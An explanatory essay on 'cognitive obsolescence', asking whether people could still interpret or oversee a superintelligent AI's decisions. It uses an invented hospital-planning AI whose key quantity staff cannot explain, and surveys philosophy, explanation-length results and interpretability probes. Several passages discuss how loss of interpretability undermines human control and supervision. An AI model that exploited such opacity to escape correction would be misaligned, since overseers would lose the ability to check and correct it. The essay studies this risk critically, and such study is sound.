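# Cognitive obsolescence: whether people could still interpret the decisions of a superintelligent AI

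## What would it mean to be left behind in understanding?

Cognitive obsolescence is the condition in which people can no longer interpret the decisions that shape their lives, whatever technology they have. It is one possible consequence of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all kinds of thinking. It could happen even if the AI never harmed people or escaped their control, which is what much of the writing about superintelligence is about. People might have all the benefits of the technology, including better medicine and cheaper energy than anyone before them, and still be unable to understand the reasons for the decisions that affect them.

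Stated that loosely, the claim conflates several ideas, so a few terms need definitions. A framework is the set of concepts and rules of inference that a person or system uses to reach a decision. To interpret a decision is to say in one's own concepts what was decided, on what grounds, and what would have changed it. Understanding requires more, namely the ability to explain why something holds, answer what-if questions about it and apply it to new cases. A patient who knows that the surgeon removed her gallbladder because of stones, and would otherwise have left it in, has interpreted the surgeon's decision without understanding much about bile.

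Checking means establishing that a result meets a stated requirement, the specification, without following how the result came about. For example, anyone with a calculator can check that two large numbers multiply to a third without learning how anyone found those two numbers.

### An invented case: the hospital plan

Suppose a regional health authority runs nine hospitals for 1.2 million people and asks a superintelligent AI for a ten-year plan. The plan closes one maternity unit, moves sixty beds from the coast to an inland town and keeps a ward empty every February. All of these decisions are based on a quantity that the AI devised and computes each week for each hospital. It has no human name, so the staff call it Q. Q tends to rise when bed occupancy, waiting time and staff fatigue do, but it is not any one of them or a weighted sum of them.

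After some months the staff can predict many of the AI's decisions. They notice that when Q at a hospital passes a certain level, the AI requests patient transfers within two weeks, so they start booking ambulances early. They can also check the plan against a specification, for example that every resident lives within 45 minutes of an emergency department, that the plan stays within budget, and that it would have coped with the past five years' admissions. They can run these checks without knowing what Q is.

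Explaining the plan is harder, but the staff can do part of it. They can tell a journalist that the beds are going inland because Q is high there and extra beds bring it down. They can also rerun the plan with different inputs and report what changes. But they cannot say why Q should count for more than waiting times, or whether Q would still be a good guide in an epidemic unlike any in the records.

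They can also object that the plan is unfair to elderly people in one valley, who will have to travel further, and they can refuse to carry it out. But they cannot argue with the reasons behind it. Even if they found statistically that Q forecasts badly for hospitals in seaside towns, they would not know whether Q was flawed or was tracking something other than what they had tested it against.

The distinctive part of the claim about cognitive obsolescence is that people would lack the concepts to understand the AI's reasons. In the invented case, the health authority has the AI, the firm that sells it has published every line of the computation, and the staff can trace how each week's Q is calculated from the admissions data, but they still cannot say what Q measures. Unequal access and secrecy are also real problems, but they are old ones and don't require a superintelligence. A poorer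 region might have no access to the AI, which money would fix. The firm might keep the formula for Q secret, in which case a court order or a better contract could make it available to the staff.

### The argument

The claim can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. Superintelligent AI will make decisions that shape people's lives within frameworks that people do not grasp.
2. People cannot interpret a decision that a system reaches within a framework they do not grasp.
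3. Controlling an AI, and taking part in the decisions that govern one's life, both require interpreting those decisions.

It follows that people will lose both control and participation. The reasoning seems logically sound, so whether the conclusion holds depends on how strongly one reads the premises.

"Do not grasp", in the first, could mean that people have not yet learned a framework or that they never could. Teaching might close the first kind of gap. A permanent gap requires some limit on human minds, which is a much stronger claim. "People" is also ambiguous. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out that the computer scientist Donald Michie treated intelligibility as a relation between a system, what it communicates and the person who receives it. The same message can therefore be clear to a statistician and opaque to a nurse.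 Most people in any region already live under decisions that only specialists can interpret, but they can hire those specialists, elect them or call them as witnesses. The claim about superintelligence is that no such specialists would exist.

The second premise is not true by definition. To interpret a decision, people need only their own concepts, and the AI might be able to explain Q in terms of beds and waiting times well enough for the staff to know what would have changed the plan. They would then have to trust that the explanation was faithful, which is a serious difficulty but a different one from having no interpretation at all.

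As for the third, the authority's board can reject a plan that it cannot interpret, which is a blunt form of control. Whether this is enough depends partly on what control is for. Advocates of "meaningful human control" want more than a right of refusal. They ask that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions trace back to people who understand their role. Whether the power to reject plans is enough also depends on semantic stability, meaning whether a phrase like "patient safety" in the board's instructions keeps referring to the same things as the AI's framework changes.

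The sections that follow test these premises.

### Earlier versions of the worry

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. Its evidence is programs that played checkers. A simple program scored each possible move by weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also stopped from time to time to work out which weights fitted its record of wins and losses, then played on with the new weights. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. The programmer still knew which factors the program used but had not devised the strategy it was now playing.

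Wiener allowed that people might, in principle, eventually make sense of any machine they could build, but he worried that they would do so too late. Machines work faster than people, and although people remain free to criticise them, "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles are sound but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

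This claim is about speed and doesn't depend on the AI using alien concepts, but the health authority would still have a serious problem. If the staff need six years to work out what Q is, and the AI replaces Q after two, they will eventually understand how the AI used to make decisions, but too late to supervise it well. A defender of the main argument can therefore give up the claim that human minds have a permanent limit and still keep much of the conclusion.

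*The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes a demonstration at a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had worked backwards through the endgame of king and queen against king and rook to compile a table of the best move in every position, about four million in all. The side with the queen can win from all but a few starting positions, and masters can ordinarily do so against any human defence. Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against a program using his table. They failed over many attempts, though every position they faced was winning. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which every chess player learns never to do in that ending. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but Thompson could tell them only that the move was in the table,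 and the program provided no further explanation.

Thompson had hidden nothing. Anyone could have printed the table and looked up any move, and the masters would have understood the play no better, so the case shows that a system can be fully disclosed and still not be intelligible. It is weaker evidence for the claim about frameworks. The table held only positions and moves, so the machine was not using a concept that Berliner and Day lacked. Perhaps some compact idea that a person could learn did explain the odd defensive play, but a table of moves could not supply it.

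Michie called the missing ingredient a "conceptual interface", a means for a machine and its users to share knowledge in the form of concepts. His "human window" is the narrow band, between two extremes of program design, in which people can comprehend what a program does. At one extreme, a program plays an endgame by looking up stored answers, which takes a great deal of memory and hardly any calculation. At the other, it searches ahead through every line of play, which takes a great deal of calculation and hardly any memory. The first program can offer only a move as its explanation, which is too little. The second can print out its entire analysis, perhaps a million positions, which is too much for anyone to digest. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* makes the idea more exact by separating what people can understand from what they can carry out. The rules of chess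 plus an instruction to search to the end are easy to understand and to check for correctness, but nobody has the memory to carry them out. A table of stored answers is as simple to use as a telephone directory, but its entries explain nothing. The human window contains the methods that a person can both understand and carry out. In chess, these methods sort positions into classes and attach a move or an intermediate goal to each class, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

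So the window depends primarily on how much a person can remember and how many steps they can work through. Concepts matter because they reduce the demands on both. A well-chosen class of positions replaces thousands of table entries. Q could be seen as such a class, suited to a system with far more memory than a hospital planner has. If so, being "too big to follow" and having "no concept for it" may differ less than they seem to.

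Michie thought the danger was practical and already present. Around 1975 the Dutch steel company Hoogovens opened a highly automated rolling mill at IJmuiden, and output fell. As van Emden and Vellino retell it, the operators could not understand the mill's behaviour under computer control. At first they were tempted to override it when it was working as intended. Then they learned to stand back, and failed to step in when they should have. Michie and Johnston add that operators sometimes left the control stations altogether. They give the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as another example, since between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes and a presidential commission blamed the operators' confusion for turning an incident into a serious accident. Neither case involved ideas beyond human reach. Engineers had written the mill's control programs and could presumably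 have explained them. But the cases do support something like the third premise, at least for people who must intervene at short notice, that an operator who cannot interpret what a system is doing tends to act at the wrong moments.

In 1982 Danny Kopec, a chess master who took his doctorate under Michie at Edinburgh, used chess endgames and several real disasters to examine what happens when a machine's advice falls outside the human window. The following year he and Michie wrote a report on the problem, titled "Mismatch Between Machine Representations and Human Concepts".

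Michie and Johnston's remedy was to build machines to fit people. They wrote that people should be able to refute a system's decisions as well as inspect them, and that designers should give up some performance to make this possible. They thought the loss acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper. Later researchers took up parts of the programme. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) treats a person's ability to refute a machine's explanation as sufficient evidence that the explanation is intelligible. The health authority's staff cannot do this with Q. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments in which people learned from machine-generated explanations, and finds that these can harm comprehension as well as help it. The proposed reason, described in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), is that learning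 sometimes means searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage. Publishing more about Q could therefore leave the staff understanding it less.

If designers can keep a powerful AI inside the human window, then the first premise is false, at least for as long as they choose to accept the trade-offs. Michie and Johnston were not confident that they would. They proposed a ratio, people's comprehension of their surroundings divided by the complexity of those surroundings, and believed that it had begun to fall during the previous decade, though they offered no way to measure either quantity. In their worst case, by the year 2500 or 3000 people would be living in automated cities as "uncomprehending parasites", like fleas on a dog.

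The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined something gentler in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in the form of an editorial in a scientific journal. Gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans", who share their findings through digital brain-to-brain transfer, which ordinary people cannot use. Nobody has sent the journal any original research for 25 years. Human scientists now interpret metahuman science instead, by deciphering translated papers, taking apart devices to learn what physical principles they use, and observing laboratories from a distance. They live in an economy of abundance and are in no danger of extinction.

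Chiang's story is not evidence that any of this will happen, but it separates the loss of understanding from the other things people fear from superior minds, which makes it easier to ask how bad that loss would be by itself. Chiang's answer is mixed. The interpreters do make progress, since experiments have confirmed one reading of some decade-old papers on immunology, and the editorial argues that people may spot applications that would not occur to metahumans. But parents who choose the therapy must either watch their child become incomprehensible to them or keep the child from its own kind, and almost all parents have stopped choosing it. The story also leaves out half of the argument above, because its metahumans do research but do not appear to run hospitals.

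### A recent statement, and its numbers

In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) make one of the strongest versions of the claim that people could be left behind. They see "a growing fracture between what humanity can do and what it understands", and they think the danger lies in an intellectual gap that people could never close. A superintelligence that far ahead, they argue, would be as indifferent to people as people are to ants. If AI does displace humanity, they think it is more likely to do so through gradual obsolescence than through direct destruction. They concede that no evidence yet confirms this and reply that a lack of evidence does not show that it won't happen, which is true but gives no reason to expect it.

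A set of figures gives their case an air of precision. They write that a machine with an IQ of 200 would still be a competitor, but that people would be invisible to one with an IQ of 1000. They equate an IQ above 1000 with a million times human problem-solving capacity, which would leave humanity with 0.0001% of the total.

These figures don't measure anything, because an IQ score only shows where a person stands among others who took the same test. Testers set the average at 100 and, on the usual scale, make 15 points equal to one standard deviation, a measure of spread. About one person in 76 billion would score 200, and far fewer people than that are alive. A score of 1000 is 60 standard deviations above the average, and the odds of reaching it would be one in a number with more than 780 digits. No group of test-takers could give such a score a meaning. IQ points also don't convert into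 amounts of problem-solving, since someone who scores 140 does not have twice the capacity of someone who scores 70. The 0.0001% is only the reciprocal of the assumed factor of a million. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane themselves remark, a few paragraphs later, that IQ is a narrow measure of performance on tests.

Even a sound measure of how far an AI outperforms people would not show whether the first premise is true. A system that reasoned entirely in human concepts, but much faster and with fewer mistakes, could outperform people at every task, and they could still follow its reasons if they had the time.

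## Are there ideas that no human could understand?

Extra time would not help people understand an idea that a human mind cannot form. Philosophers disagree about whether such ideas exist. The strongest version of the first premise, that people could never learn a superintelligent AI's framework, is true only if such ideas exist.

The claim that some ideas are beyond any human's understanding is easily confused with weaker claims. One is that people are very unlikely to think of an idea themselves, though they could use it once someone stated it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on what may be alien about language models, distinguishes such ideas from those that are not cognitively available to people. Another is that people would need a very long time, such as ten thousand years, to work through an idea. They could understand it in principle, but not soon enough to help someone waiting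 on a decision.

### Cognitive closure

The usual term for a limit in principle on what a mind can understand is cognitive closure, which comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind's ways of forming concepts cannot lead to an understanding of it. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot acquire the concept of an electron, even though electrons are real and not inherently mysterious.

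McGinn also imagines a creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, as David Hume thought human ideas were. This creature could never form the concept of an atom, so it could not understand any theory that relied on atoms. It might still notice that ice melts and wonder why. A mind can therefore recognise a problem whose solution it could never understand.

He thinks people are in this position about how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that people have no way to grasp that property. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals things laid out in space, and he cannot conceive of any spatial property that would explain the link between brain and consciousness. He thinks inference doesn't help either. People form theoretical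 concepts by extending what they observe, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object, and explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn has confused two conditions. People are representationally closed to something if they can never produce the true theory of it. They are psychologically closed if they can never intuitively grasp the true theory, even when they have it. Quantum mechanics may be an example of psychological closure. Physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles accurately, though perhaps nobody can intuitively grasp how a particle can be in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's evidence is bewilderment, which shows psychological closure at most. They do not claim to have shown that human minds are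 open to everything.

This seems right about part of McGinn's argument, since he does ask readers to try to conceive of a property that would remove their sense of mystery. But his claim about how people extend their concepts concerns which theories they can produce, so it needs a separate answer. One of his own examples gives a reason to doubt that claim. John Locke held that people could never have a true science of matter because perception constrained their ideas of matter so sharply, and McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

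Vlerick and Boudry's distinction is less reassuring when applied to the invented health authority than to physics. A physicist without any intuitive picture of a particle can still answer what-if questions and apply the theory to new cases, which is most of what understanding requires. The authority's staff can compute Q, the quantity behind the AI's hospital plan, but they can't say why it should outweigh waiting times. A board that has to give residents reasons may have little use for a true theory that nobody grasps, even if the theory is good enough for making predictions.

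Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, a superintelligence might not be better placed to understand it. He calls a problem relatively closed if some minds could solve it and others couldn't, as people can do arithmetic and armadillos can't. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, including a superintelligent AI. He also denies that greater intelligence would be enough, since descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still fail if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. Jerry Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, suggests that not being smart enough and being "smart in the wrong way" may be the same thing. The difference matters to McGinn's argument, because an AI that only did what people already do, but better, would gain no concepts that people couldn't have.

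A system that forms concepts by procedures people don't share might still have concepts that people could never acquire. But McGinn's examples are philosophical problems, and they give no particular reason to expect such concepts in a plan for maternity beds.

### What the limits of animals show

Closure owes much of its appeal to a comparison with animals. If monkeys can grasp what rats cannot, and people can grasp what monkeys cannot, it would be odd for the series to end with people. Thomas Nagel makes a similar argument about people with a permanent mental age of nine. They cannot conceive of many things that other adults can, and there might be beings who can likewise conceive of things that ordinary adults cannot. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that this argument explains why it seems natural that unreachable ideas exist, but does not answer philosophers who think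 they have an argument against their existence.

The inference also has a gap, because abilities can have thresholds. One adding machine may handle longer numbers than another, but both can only add. A programmable computer is different in kind because it can run any program, given enough time and memory. The central disagreement is whether human thought has passed a similar threshold, and more examples of animals that haven't passed it won't settle it.

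### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that can be explained. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online forum discussion, reproduces the passage. Deutsch writes that if people lack only speed or memory, they can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no machine could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing this is tantamount to believing in the supernatural.

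The first half of this argument rests on Alan Turing's work on universal computation. In *The Deutsch Files II*, a conversation with Naval (2024), Deutsch concluded from that work that aliens could have computers that are faster or have more memory than human ones, but none that could compute anything human computers can't. He allows that this would change if current physics turned out to be wrong.

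But a universal computer can execute any sequence of steps without understanding them. One forum commenter remarks that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that small inputs give unmanageably large numbers, but he would still have nothing to say about the result. Another points out that he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic in kindergarten, which would have let him perform any computation. He would have had no idea why he was doing it, and if he had forgotten a rule he could not have worked it out again. The health authority's staff, who can calculate Q by hand, are in much the same position.

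A defender of Deutsch in the same discussion says that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining, because if he had, he would not have needed the second half of his argument. This is a fair reading, but it makes the argument rely more on that second half, which is the weaker one. McGinn's position shows how an explanation could exist but be out of human reach, without anything supernatural. The theory of consciousness he has in mind is as prosaic as the theory of how the liver makes bile, and a different kind of mind might find it easily. Deutsch is tentative about related matters. He writes that his view that an AI would be a general-purpose explainer like a person is a guess, and he assumes that there are no intermediate levels because he knows of no plausible argument that there are.

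Deutsch gave a more direct argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If grasping some concept required special hardware that people lack, he argued, that hardware could only be another computer. A device that sent the right signals to the rest of the brain could then do the same job, and anyone with the device could grasp the concept.

People may be able to understand anything, but only if "people" includes those with new parts in their brains. Edward, interpreting Nagel, doesn't count anyone whose mental faculties have improved that dramatically as one of "us". Deutsch has an extremely broad sense of what a mind can do. He told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If apes can understand quantum theory in this sense, the health authority can't infer what its staff could learn by next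 year from the claim that people can understand anything.

Deutsch's argument challenges the claim that no improvement of any kind could ever let people understand everything a superintelligent AI does. It does not rule out that people with their present brains and ordinary tools may be unable to grasp some of it. He also grants that a person's lifetime limits how many conversations they can have, and that some computations would take longer than the universe will last.

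### Davidson and the untranslatable framework

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) asks whether anyone can make sense of a set of concepts that cannot be translated at all. His objection does not concern how intelligent people are.

He holds that languages share a conceptual scheme when it is possible to translate between them. A completely alien scheme would then belong to a language whose sentences were largely true but which nobody could translate into ours. But people understand what it means for a foreign sentence to be true only through translation. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and whoever says so has translated the German. No one could give such a condition for any sentence in a totally untranslatable language.

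Davidson imagines that people can translate Saturnian and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian, which people cannot. He asks how anyone would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian at all. If the Saturnian appeared to say so, people would have to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnian. The same doubt would arise if one AI offered to explain another's framework.

The claim about superintelligence requires only a partial failure of translation, though it would be hard to defend if it required a total one. In the hospital case, the AI refers to beds, towns and dates as everyone else does, and only Q has no counterpart in the staff's vocabulary. Davidson accepts that a language can contain predicates that match nothing in another language. He writes that we can make sense of such breakdowns if they are local, because the translation around them succeeds.

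Davidson rejects the further step of calling these local failures a difference in conceptual schemes. To interpret speakers at all, one must assume that they are right about most things, an assumption he calls charity. Even with that assumption, nothing forces an interpreter to say that the speakers have different concepts rather than different beliefs, or the reverse. The staff are in this position when they cannot tell whether Q is flawed or tracking something else, and his essay gives them no general way to decide.

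Davidson also says in parentheses that he will neglect possible asymmetries. Asymmetry is the main worry with superintelligence, because an AI that has learned human languages might be able to put everything people say into its own terms, while people could not put what it says into theirs.

Even full translation would not guarantee understanding. Edward describes a child who knows how to play chess and watches a game in which one player resigns. The players tell the child that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child can't follow, and tests suggest that this child never will, except in simple positions. The child isn't missing any concept, since the explanation uses only kings, moves and other things the child already knows about. Davidson's argument therefore leaves open local and one-way failures of translation, as well as explanations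 that people can translate completely but still not follow.

### Computations that nobody can survey

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them.

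Humphreys says "impossible, given the nature of" a person because of the speed and complexity of the calculations, which is a limit in practice rather than in principle. He notes that researchers worked by hand through the first versions of two famous simulations, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation and John Conway's Game of Life. Each step was easy, but modern versions have too many steps for a person to work through. Humphreys defends the emphasis on practice on the grounds that a weather model is useless for prediction if it takes longer to run than the weather takes to arrive, whatever someone could do with it in principle.

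Opacity in his sense does not determine whether people understand a result. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be a mountain of tape, and a reader would have no idea how to recognise temperature or turbulence in it. Knowing every step is therefore not enough for understanding. It is not always necessary either, because someone who has the concept of temperature can explain why ice melts in a warm room without tracking a single molecule. Understanding depends on whether there is a higher-level concept that people can learn. Humphreys adds that some simulations produce large-scale patterns that need new descriptions and that no one could have reached without running the simulations. Q might be such a description.

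There may also be no such concept. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) treats understanding as breaking something complex into a chain of steps, each within human capacity, and argues that an irreducible strategy has no such chain. Its main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Human experts first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move proved decisive. The paper concludes that people physically cannot access the reasons for such moves.

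One surprising move does not show that some ideas are beyond human understanding, because experts can miss a reason that they are able to understand later. If understanding a move only required being able to follow each step of the computation behind it, every move would qualify, since any computation breaks down into steps small enough for a person to carry out. But there might be no reasonably short chain of reasons for the move that a player could also use in other games.

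Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more exact result about length. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that an AI gives to output y when its input is x. (This Q is a probability and has nothing to do with the hospital quantity.) Let |e| be the number of characters in an explanation and L the number of bits needed per character. Finally, let C(y|x) be the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Leaving out constants and small logarithmic terms,

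−log₂ Q(y|x) + L × |e| ≥ C(y|x).

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation "completely faithful" if a computer can recover the AI's output probabilities from it. A standard code can then specify the actual output y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits. The explanation and the code together form a program for producing y, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program. If the AI predicts well, the code is short, so the explanation must be long when the right answers are complex. For instance, if the shortest program takes 700,000 bits and the AI is almost certain of the answer, an explanation at 7 bits per character needs about 100,000 characters, or roughly 17,000 words.

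The theorem is less of a threat to interpreting decisions than it first appears. A program can always print y directly, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. For a yes-or-no decision about closing a ward, the inequality requires almost nothing of an explanation. The single word "yes" would count as a completely faithful explanation of the AI's response to that input, though it gives no grounds for the decision. Interpreting a decision also doesn't require a recipe for reproducing everything the AI might output. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter. The theorem does mean that a short explanation of a long and complex plan will leave something out, and the staff would need some other way to find out whether the omissions were important.

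### How much explanation is there time to read?

Vlerick and Boudry use "cognitive closure" only for what people cannot know in principle, not for what they never learn because they lack time or resources. But a shortage of time could be just as serious for the health authority, and it can at least be estimated.

Assume an adult reads 240 words a minute, or 14,400 an hour, and can do this for six hours a day on 220 working days a year. Suppose the AI makes 200 decisions each working day across the nine hospitals and writes a separate explanation for each.

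| Words per explanation | Time for one reader | Readers needed for 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12.5 minutes | 7 |
| 300,000 | 3.5 working days | about 700 |
| 30 million | 19 months | about 69,000 |
| 1 billion | 53 years | about 2.3 million |

If each explanation is 3,000 words long, the authority needs a small office to read them. At 300,000 words, about the length of a very long novel, it needs a large and expensive department. At a billion words, it would need more readers than the region has residents, and no one could finish a single explanation in a forty-year career.

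Hiring more readers helps with the number of decisions but not with the length of each explanation. At most two weeks pass between a high Q and the patient transfers that follow. One person can read about 860,000 words in that time, so no individual could finish a longer explanation before the transfers. Several people could divide it among themselves, but then each would know only a part. The child in Edward's example would not understand the checkmate any better if four friends each followed one of the moves. Understanding an explanation also takes more than reading it once, and these figures allow no time for rereading, working through examples or noticing mistakes.

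The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. If two hundred decisions all depend on Q, the staff could learn Q once and then read a short note about each decision, as doctors and engineers already do with the concepts of their professions. Even a very long course of study would then be worthwhile, as long as the concept stayed in use.

The most defensible version of the claim is therefore close to Wiener's, which is about speed. If learning Q took 30 million words of reading and the AI replaced Q after two years, the staff would have about five months to use what they had learned. Requiring the AI to keep Q for ten years would give them more than eight years, but the AI would presumably perform somewhat worse.

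## Do AI systems already use concepts that people lack?

Q, the quantity behind the hospital plan, is an invented example of a machine-only concept, meaning a distinction that an AI system represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for. Researchers can look for real examples because they can record every number an AI computes, but it is harder to work out what those numbers mean.

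### How researchers find concepts in a network

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce an output. A language model does this for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A single number rarely means much, so researchers look for patterns across many.

One tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents sentiment, they might record its activations on favourable and hostile film reviews and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new reviews, the activations contain information about sentiment. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't need labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and approximately rebuilds any activation by adding a few of them together.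 Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

Neither tool shows that the model uses the information. Researchers test that by changing a pattern and checking whether the output changes. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes an experiment in which removing a single pattern made a model much less likely to refuse requests, and adding it produced more refusals. In a study of networks trained on artificial languages, however, some patterns matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed.

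Probes can only find concepts that researchers have thought to label. Even features from a sparse autoencoder tend to count as discoveries only when someone can name them. *Xeno-Interpretability* therefore argues that the concepts found so far may look familiar because of how people search, and compares this to Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens. This fair criticism means that the lack of known machine-only concepts is only weak evidence that none exist, though the criticism is not evidence that they do.

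### Three sets of distinctions

In the paper, M is the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, and X is the rest (X = M \ H). Human concepts that the model doesn't use are not in any of these sets.

A distinction belongs in M only if the model's internal activity reliably tracks something across different contexts and affects what the model does. Researchers could establish both without knowing what the distinction means. They might know where a pattern occurs, when it is active and what happens when they suppress it, which is roughly what the hospital staff know about Q.

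The word "adequately" leaves some room for argument, and what counts as adequate changes over time. Nobody had the concept of entropy until the nineteenth century, so a model that used it in 1800 would have had a machine-only concept until physicists worked it out. Finding a machine-only concept therefore would not show that people could never learn it, and researchers have already taught chess grandmasters some concepts from the program AlphaZero. The claim that machine-only concepts exist is thus much weaker than McGinn's claim about cognitive closure.

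### The counting argument

*Xeno-Interpretability* also argues mathematically that a network has more possible distinctions than people could ever describe.

1. Let Z be the set of all internal states that the network could be in at some point in its computation. If activations can be any real numbers, Z is infinite.
2. A property divides these states into those that have it and those that don't, so each property corresponds to a subset of Z. The set of all properties is the power set of Z, written P(Z).
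3. A description is a finite string of symbols. Someone could list all such strings in order, starting with the shortest, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers.
4. Georg Cantor proved that a power set is always larger than the original set. Suppose someone paired every state with a property. The property "is a state that lacks the property paired with it" could not be paired with any state, so at least one property is always left over.
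5. P(Z) therefore has more members than there are whole numbers, and some properties have no finite description.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N possible properties. Three on/off units, for example, have 8 states and 256 properties. Each property has a finite description, since one can list the states that have it. The paper acknowledges that for real networks the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions, which can still be enormous. Forty on/off units have about 1.1 trillion states, and most of their properties need a description of about 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes, because there are far fewer short descriptions than properties.

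But a network couldn't use most of these properties either. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. The model's own program can serve as a description of any distinction it computes, so that description doesn't need to be much longer than 16 gigabytes. The argument is based on every possible way of dividing up the states, and nearly all of these are arbitrary divisions that no trained model makes.

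A concept can also have a description without having a meaning that people grasp. "States in which the twelfth number exceeds 0.7" is a short and exact description, but nobody would know what it meant. According to the paper, researchers would identify machine-only concepts by their coordinates or by the procedure that detects them. Both are finite descriptions, so the paper is not concerned with properties that have no description. It says that whether trained models contain machine-only concepts is an open empirical question.

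### What would count as finding one

The paper proposes three signs of a machine-only concept. Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts, changing that structure affects the model's computation or behaviour, and attempts to explain what it means give weak or inconsistent answers even though the structure is stable. One imagined example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes these cases, but the model might be grouping them by something more precise.

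The first two signs are standard ways to show that a model uses a representation. The third is less reliable, because people might also give inconsistent answers about a concept that nobody has guessed yet, or about a feature that mixes several ordinary concepts. The result also depends on whom researchers ask. People who don't play chess might describe a feature for knight outposts in a dozen ways, while a chess coach would recognise it immediately.

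Nobody has yet shown that a machine-only concept exists. The examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are hypothetical, including a table of structures such as the "echoid" and "latent attractor". The closest real cases it mentions involve artificial senses. An electronic nose records a smell as the changing responses of an array of gas sensors. A network trained on these recordings might group smells in ways that don't match any human category. That seems plausible, but to show that such a grouping is a machine-only concept, someone would have to find one and then fail to explain it in terms of chemistry.

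### A chess network that seems to grow less human

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks more like direct evidence. The researchers studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes on 1,500 expert-labelled positions to detect six strategic concepts in the network's layers, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18, the deepest layer tested. Guessing would score 50% if half the positions contained the concept. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

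But a lower score only shows that these probes were worse at detecting the concept. The early layers are close to a plain record of where the pieces stand, so a probe could learn to recognise central pawn play from that record even if the network had no such concept. By layer 15 the network is close to choosing a move and may have discarded information it no longer needs. Either could explain the lower score without the network having replaced human concepts with alien ones.

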